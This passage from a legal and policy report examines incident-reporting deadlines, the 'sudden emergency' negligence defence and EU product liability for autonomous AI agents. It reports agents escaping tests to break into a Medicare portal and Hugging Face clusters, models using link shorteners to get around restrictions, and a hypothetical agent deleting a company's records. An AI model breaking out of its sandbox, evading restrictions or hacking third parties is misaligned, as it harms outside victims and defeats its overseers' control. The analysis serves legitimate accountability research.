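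The EU code already requires signatories to track serious incidents, follow outside sources such as media reports and research papers, and give users and third parties clear ways to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Commission also wants providers of high-risk systems to record relevant information continuously, warning that it is often lost or overwritten before a provider knows about an incident (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

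California's emergency office could make a smaller improvement by asking developers when they discovered the incident. State law requires the report form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Without the discovery date, the office can't tell from the form whether a report met the 15-day deadline or how long the incident went unnoticed.

### How short should a deadline be?

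A short reporting deadline gives other people less time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The flaw in the Medicare portal let a visitor run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI knew of it by 12 August, but Services Australia began checking and repairing the portal only around 14 September. During those 33 days, a criminal could have found and used the same flaw. OpenAI's agents had also found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system, which anyone else who found it could have used.

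Early notice also gives victims more time to save evidence. A victim that keeps its logs for 90 days would have had 32 days to save them, instead of six, if it had been notified within 72 hours of discovery.

People who favour longer deadlines answer that early reports are often wrong and take up responders' time. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay, saying it had meant to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

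OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its first report, but the report was still inaccurate. In that email, sent on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, which gave Services Australia no reason to change its passwords. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, said that the model had retrieved some credentials, according to the text in IT-Online. One case can't show how often early reports are wrong, but here a quick warning with a recommendation to replace all credentials would have been more useful than the more confident email of 10 September.

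The number of reports is a better reason for caution. Anthropic's October disclosure included models that used link-shortening services to get around restrictions, and others that obtained public data without paying the usual fee. If developers had to report every such event within three days, agencies would receive many notices that needed no action and might take longer to reach a serious one. In Philadelphia, faster notice would have changed little because the spam filter had already stopped the tip. The code's approach of setting deadlines by type of harm is therefore sensible.

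A developer can send a short warning first and a full report later. California allows amended reports, and Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report. Under the code, developers send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Finding the root cause may take that long, but a victim can start responding with just the name of the affected system, the time of the intrusion and the addresses the agent used. The arguments for a longer deadline mostly concern the full report, so a limit of a day or two for warning the victim seems reasonable.

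Developers may still hesitate because a quick report could be used against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice.

### What happens after a report

Reporting laws do not themselves require anyone to stop an incident. SB 53's reporting section requires the emergency office to "review" a developer's report, but it sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the office to act on what it finds. It also doesn't require the developer to shut down the agent. A separate part of the law requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, according to CalMatters (2025). These developers must therefore follow a response plan, but they decide what it contains.

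Article 73 goes further by requiring the provider, after reporting, to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. In an ordinary case, the authority could therefore act as late as 22 days after the provider became aware of the incident. That may be soon enough to withdraw a faulty product, but the agents at Hugging Face took control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

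An Australian government review is examining whether AI companies should have to report such breaches (The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*), and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). It should also cover how the government handled the notice, because Services Australia took 12 days to request the briefing and supporting evidence that OpenAI had offered in its email.

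## Whether courts accept "too fast to respond" as a defence

A developer that reports an incident on time may still have to pay for the harm. If an AI agent did the damage within minutes, the developer may argue that nobody could have stopped it. American courts have accepted a similar argument from drivers and others for more than a century, under the sudden emergency doctrine. But the doctrine covers only what people do once an emergency has begun, and it rarely helps someone who carelessly caused the emergency or should have prepared for it. As of mid-November 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether an agent's speed excuses its developer.

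### The three elements

In negligence cases, courts compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. An emergency is one of those circumstances. The jury instruction in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Lyons v. Midnight Sun Transportation Services, Inc* (1996), a case about a fatal road accident, required the defence to prove three things:

- a sudden and unexpected peril put someone in imminent danger, or appeared to;
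- the driver did not cause the emergency;
- the driver acted as a reasonably careful person would have acted in similar circumstances.

A defendant who proves all three isn't negligent, even if another choice would have turned out better. If the defendant fails to prove one of them, the jury applies the ordinary rules of negligence, and the defendant may still win.

The taxi driver in *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941) satisfied all three. An armed robber being chased by his victim got into the taxi and told the driver to get him away, according to Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*. The driver jumped out of the running cab, which mounted the pavement and hit a mother and her two small children, who sued the taxi company. Abandoning a running car in a city street would normally be negligent, but the court dismissed the claim because the driver had a gun at his back, had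 no time to think, and had done nothing to bring the robber there.

The second element was harder in the New York Court of Appeals' *Rivera v. New York City Transit Authority* (1991). Milton Rivera staggered off a subway platform in front of an arriving train and died. The operator testified that he first saw Rivera staggering from 30 to 60 feet away and braked at once. At 20 miles per hour, roughly the speed both sides' experts estimated, the train needed 100 feet to stop, so braking could not have saved him. At 15 miles per hour it needed 48 to 60 feet, so it might just have stopped in time if the operator braked from 60 feet away.

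The widow's expert said that it was negligent to enter a station at more than 15 miles per hour. Her case therefore depended partly on the operator's conduct before Rivera fell, and on whether the operator could have seen Rivera staggering earlier. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury on emergencies, and the jury put 85 per cent of the fault on the transit authority. The appeal court ordered a new trial because a jury could reasonably have found that the operator faced a real emergency. It added that the new jury should also be told that an emergency does not ordinarily excuse people whose own negligence created it.

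### Emergencies that people should expect

In 2001 the same court refused to treat a sheet of ice as an emergency in *Caristo v. Sanzone*. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Augustine Sanzone was driving downhill on Staten Island when his car slid 175 to 200 feet, passed a stop sign and hit another car. He had met no ice until then, but the temperature was 22 degrees Fahrenheit, and snow, rain and hail had been falling for at least two hours. The court held that ice in such weather could not be sudden and unexpected. A dissenting judge thought that few drivers ever meet a sheet of ice that long, and that the jury should have decided whether it was an emergency.

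The court took the same approach in *Lifson v City of Syracuse* (2011), where a driver killed a pedestrian while turning west late on a February afternoon. He said the sun had suddenly blinded him. Chief Judge Lippman answered that everyone knows a low sun can dazzle drivers heading west. Judge Smith dissented, arguing that an event can be foreseeable in general and still take a careful person by surprise.

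Earlier decisions supported Smith. In one, the court held that a child running out from between parked cars could still be an emergency, even though the driver knew that children were playing beside the road. In another, the New York Court of Appeals (1996) ruled in favour of a bus driver who knew that cars often turned across the front of buses at a particular junction but could still be surprised when one did.

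The outcomes may depend more on whether the person could reasonably have reduced the danger beforehand than on whether it was foreseeable, since the bus driver knew at least as much about his danger as Sanzone did about the ice. Sanzone could have driven more slowly that morning or stayed at home, but a bus driver can't stop for every car that might cut in. The court didn't state this as its test, but it fits the results and is a useful way to think about AI developers.

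### Why some states dropped the jury instruction

Judges originally used the doctrine to protect injured people. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who was even slightly at fault got nothing. In 1839 the US Supreme Court approved an early version of the instruction in a case about a couple who had jumped from a runaway coach whose driver was drunk. Without that instruction, the jury might have blamed them for jumping. Most states now let juries divide the fault between the parties, so injured people need this protection less, and defendants often ask for the instruction instead.

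In *Lyons*, the Alaska Supreme Court called the instruction "a generally useless appendage to the law of negligence" because juries already have to consider all the circumstances. It discouraged judges from using the instruction but did not rule it out in unusual cases. The Arkansas Supreme Court abolished the instruction in *Wiles v. Webb* (1997) as inherently confusing. An opinion by Justice Maynard of West Virginia's highest court kept it for rare and truly unanticipated emergencies that leave little or no time to think.

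Colorado abolished it in 2013 after another accident on ice, described in FindLaw's *Bedor v. Johnson*. Michael Johnson lost control on a patch that regularly formed on a road he knew, and there was disputed evidence that he had been speeding or drunk. The jury received the instruction and found him not negligent. The Colorado Supreme Court gave four reasons why the instruction could mislead a jury:

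- Jurors may think the judge has already found that there was an emergency and that the defendant didn't cause it.
- It doesn't define "sudden emergency".
- It suggests that people in an emergency need to take less than reasonable care.
- It draws attention to what happened during and after the emergency, and away from any earlier negligence that caused it.

Justice Eid replied in her dissent that most of the three-day trial had been about Johnson's speed and drinking, so the jury could hardly have overlooked them. She also noted that the instruction applied only to a person in an emergency "through no fault of his or her own". Neither side cited evidence about how jurors understand the instruction. The fourth reason is still a serious concern for cases involving AI, because jurors who hear a vivid, minute-by-minute account of an attack can easily forget that someone decided weeks earlier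 not to monitor a test.

Even in Alaska and Colorado, which have abolished the instruction, a defendant can still tell the jury that there were only seconds to act, and the jury can find that the defendant behaved reasonably.

### Failure to prepare

The classic American case on preparation is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs heard them and took shelter. Neither of the two tugs had a working receiver, and their owners argued that hardly any tug company supplied receivers.

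Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The owners were at fault because the tugs went to sea without a cheap device that would have given the crews time to avoid the gale. The ruling didn't depend on how the crews handled the tugs once they were in it.

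*The T.J. Hooper* also shows that an injured party has to prove the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. The court was satisfied that the tugs would have sheltered if their masters had heard the forecast.

In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the cost of reasonable care as a formula. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a test of an AI agent uses $100,000 worth of computing, and that monitoring adds 20 per cent, roughly what OpenAI reported for Astra. If monitoring would prevent half of a possible $10 million loss, it is worth its $20,000 cost once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.4 per cent per test. The dollar figures are invented, and courts seldom do such sums explicitly. But the formula explains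 why a precaution can be necessary against an unlikely event.

Other decisions have found the same kind of fault without relying on *The T.J. Hooper*. The Japanese court in the Okawa case based liability on the school's manual, and the SEC based its order against Knight Capital on missing controls. Both organisations had had a year or more to prepare, although their staff had little time to respond once the incident began.

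### Acts of God and force majeure

A defendant can also argue that a natural event caused all the harm, a defence known as an act of God. A lawyer not involved in the Camp Mystic case expects the camp to argue this about the flood. The defence applies only if the event had natural causes and reasonable foresight and care could not have prevented the harm. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), an English court excused a landowner whose ornamental lakes burst their banks in extraordinary rain, because the jury had found that she had built and maintained them properly. In 1917, the House of Lords refused the defence to the Scottish town of Greenock, which had altered the course of a stream to make a children's paddling pool. The town had to make sure that the new channel was as safe as the old one, even in exceptional rain.

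An AI developer can't easily use this defence, because people built the agent and started it. Even if a storm knocks out a monitoring system and an agent then escapes, a court would want to know why the agent kept running without monitoring.

States have a comparable excuse in international law. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state does not act wrongfully if force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Greater difficulty or expense isn't enough. A state also loses the excuse if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or together with other causes, or if it has accepted the risk.

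A government whose own AI agent damaged another country's systems would struggle to meet these conditions. Even if the agent's behaviour was unforeseen, the government would have chosen to run the agent and could usually have kept it off the internet.

Human rights courts have gone further and examined how states prepare for natural disasters. *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, concerned mudslides that hit the Caucasus town of Tyrnauz in July 2000 and killed at least eight people. The government argued that nobody could have predicted or stopped mudslides that powerful. But the town lay in a well-known mudslide area, and an earlier mudslide had badly damaged the dam that protected it. A state research institute had asked officials to repair the dam and set up observation posts to warn residents, but they did neither. Residents who had fled the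 first of the July mudslides returned home without being told of the danger of another.

The court accepted that governments have limited money and need wide discretion in dealing with natural hazards, more than they have with dangerous human activities. It still found that Russia had violated the right to life. Russia didn't have to stop the mudslide, but a few observers with radios could have given people time to leave.

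### An agent that does its harm in ten minutes

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test at 2:00 a.m. and breaks into a small company's servers. A monitor pages an engineer at 2:04. The agent deletes the company's customer records at 2:10, and the engineer stops the test at 2:20. The company sues the developer. Few juries would blame the engineer, who had six minutes to wake up, read the alert and understand it. But the developer has to defend three claims about the period before 2:04.

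The developer would first argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Its best argument, which follows Judge Smith's dissent and the bus driver's case, is that knowing agents sometimes misbehave is different from expecting this agent, in this test, to find an unknown flaw and attack a stranger. Researchers see many oddities that lead to nothing, and any oddity can look like an obvious warning after an attack.

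The company would compare the developer to Sanzone, who knew about the weather, even if not about the ice. Negligence law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held workmen's employers liable for a boy's burns from a paraffin lamp, although the explosion that burned him was unforeseeable. The company's argument gets stronger with every incident. A developer could plausibly have said in May 2026 that nobody expected agents to attack another company, but no frontier developer has been able to say so convincingly since that summer's disclosures.

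Next, the developer would deny having created the emergency. It would say that it told the agent to solve a test, not to attack anyone, and that the agent escaped through a flaw in somebody else's software. If the developer had switched off safeguards for the test, it would argue that it could not otherwise have measured how dangerous the model was, and that releasing the model without that measurement might have put far more people at risk.

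The strength of this argument depends on the rule's wording. In *Rivera*, the New York court withheld the excuse from people whose own negligence created the emergency. Under that version, a developer that ran a necessary test carefully could still qualify. In *Caristo*, the court required that the person "has not created the emergency". Under that wording, a developer that built the agent, gave it a hacking task and started it would probably not qualify, however careful it had been.

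The company could accept that the test was worthwhile and still argue that it needed stronger isolation than usual, just as a shooting range needs a wall behind the targets. The taxi driver in *Cordas* is a poor comparison for the developer, because the driver's emergency was caused by an outsider, while the developer's was caused by its own agent.

California has barred one version of this second claim. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and what caused it. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes going further and treating some AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would then be liable even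 if it had taken reasonable care, so arguments about emergencies would hardly matter. Courts have traditionally applied that rule to activities such as blasting, and it is uncertain whether they would extend it to software.

Finally, the developer would argue that it could not have prepared any better. Reasonable care doesn't require perfect containment. If the developer had isolated the test, monitored the agent and paged somebody within four minutes, it would have done more than many companies do. Automatic shutdowns stop harmless work too, and a monitor can't recognise every new kind of attack. The company would also have to show that a further precaution would have worked in the ten minutes available.

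The company would cite *The T.J. Hooper* in response. A developer can set an agent's network connection to cut off automatically when the agent contacts an address outside the test, even without knowing how it will escape. The cutoff would take seconds, and the agent in this example had ten minutes. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a legal guide for companies, already recommends "preapproved shutdown controls" and clear criteria for restarting a system. A developer that lacked these measures would find it hard to argue that nobody had thought of them, and under Hand's reasoning it wouldn't help much if its competitors lacked them too.

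The third claim will usually be the weakest, because the useful precautions are cheap and work against many kinds of failure. A developer that had taken them all might win if, for instance, an agent did its damage in the first second through a route that no automatic control could have blocked. But that developer would barely need the emergency doctrine, since it could show that it had taken reasonable care.

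A developer that lost on all three claims would not automatically be liable. In *Lyons*, the jury found the truck driver negligent but decided his negligence hadn't caused the death, so the family lost. If an agent deleted a company's records, the company would have a further problem in many American states, where negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

### What changes under the EU's product liability rules

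The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

How quickly the manufacturer's staff reacted is therefore mostly irrelevant. An agent's speed may even count against the manufacturer. If a household agent can delete a family's photographs in 40 seconds, with no confirmation and no way to undo it, a court could find the agent defective. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the family by pointing out that a hacker exploited the defect.

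The closest defence to "unforeseeable" is the exemption for undiscoverable defects. The manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Developers often host and update their software for years, so a defect that was undiscoverable at launch may become discoverable while they still control the software. Member states may remove the exemption, within limits.

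The standard is objective. In a 1997 ruling on the previous directive, the European Court of Justice held that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. AI developers could still argue, correctly given present testing methods, that nobody can list everything a large model might do and that a rare combination of inputs may reveal a defect no test would have found.

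In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a bottler's defence after a mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a child. Bottlers knew that reused glass could have hairline cracks, even though no inspection found every one. The same reasoning suggests that if a developer knows its agents sometimes break their limits, it couldn't defend itself by saying it was unable to predict which one would. The ruling concerned the old EU Product Liability Directive and doesn't bind courts outside Germany, which may decide differently.

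Even if the directive had already applied in 2026, it would have done little for that year's victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Hugging Face is a company, and its servers were business property. The model that did most of the damage there had also never been on the market. The directive will matter more when people let agents run their homes, cars and private accounts.

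A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This matters for AI because the developer usually holds the logs.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

American officials and campaigners began acting against OpenAI within weeks of its August report on Hugging Face.

| Who | When | Action |
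|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | September to November | Opens an investigation, serves a subpoena, then sues OpenAI on 16 November |
| US Senate | September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit group | 29 September | Sues OpenAI in San Francisco |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed on 30 September | Investigates OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers |
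| Florida's attorney general | By October | Asks a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it |

An investigation isn't a finding of fault, and Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* makes this point about the subpoena. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) reports the Senate inquiry, and an official confirmed the FTC's investigation to Reuters. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, notes that these inquiries were growing just as the companies began to adopt President Trump's voluntary safety framework.

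California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in the state Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out or assisting cyberattacks, both in testing and after release. That would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. But this is a prosecutor's view of the law, and no court has adopted it.

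OpenAI answered that it looked forward to giving the state information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Less than two months later, Bonta sued the company, accusing it of stonewalling investigators and lacking proper safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The stonewalling accusation concerns OpenAI's conduct long after the agents had stopped, when speed could not be an excuse, and the safeguards accusation concerns its preparation.

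LASST bases its case on the principle that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that OpenAI switched off safety classifiers and then supervised the test poorly (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). It also alleges that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If proven, these allegations would undermine any claim that the emergency was unexpected or that OpenAI hadn't created it.

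The court may never reach those questions, because Hugging Face isn't a party and LASST has to show that the incident harmed LASST itself. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance. LASST is also relying on California's anti-hacking law, which mostly punishes people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission. The dispute may therefore be more about what OpenAI knew, and whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's, than about how fast the incident happened.

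OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". No developer, including OpenAI, is known to have pleaded in court that its agents moved too fast to stop. That defence would be awkward for OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because it has already admitted that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Courts may also not rule on the question for years if the parties settle, as Knight did with the SEC.
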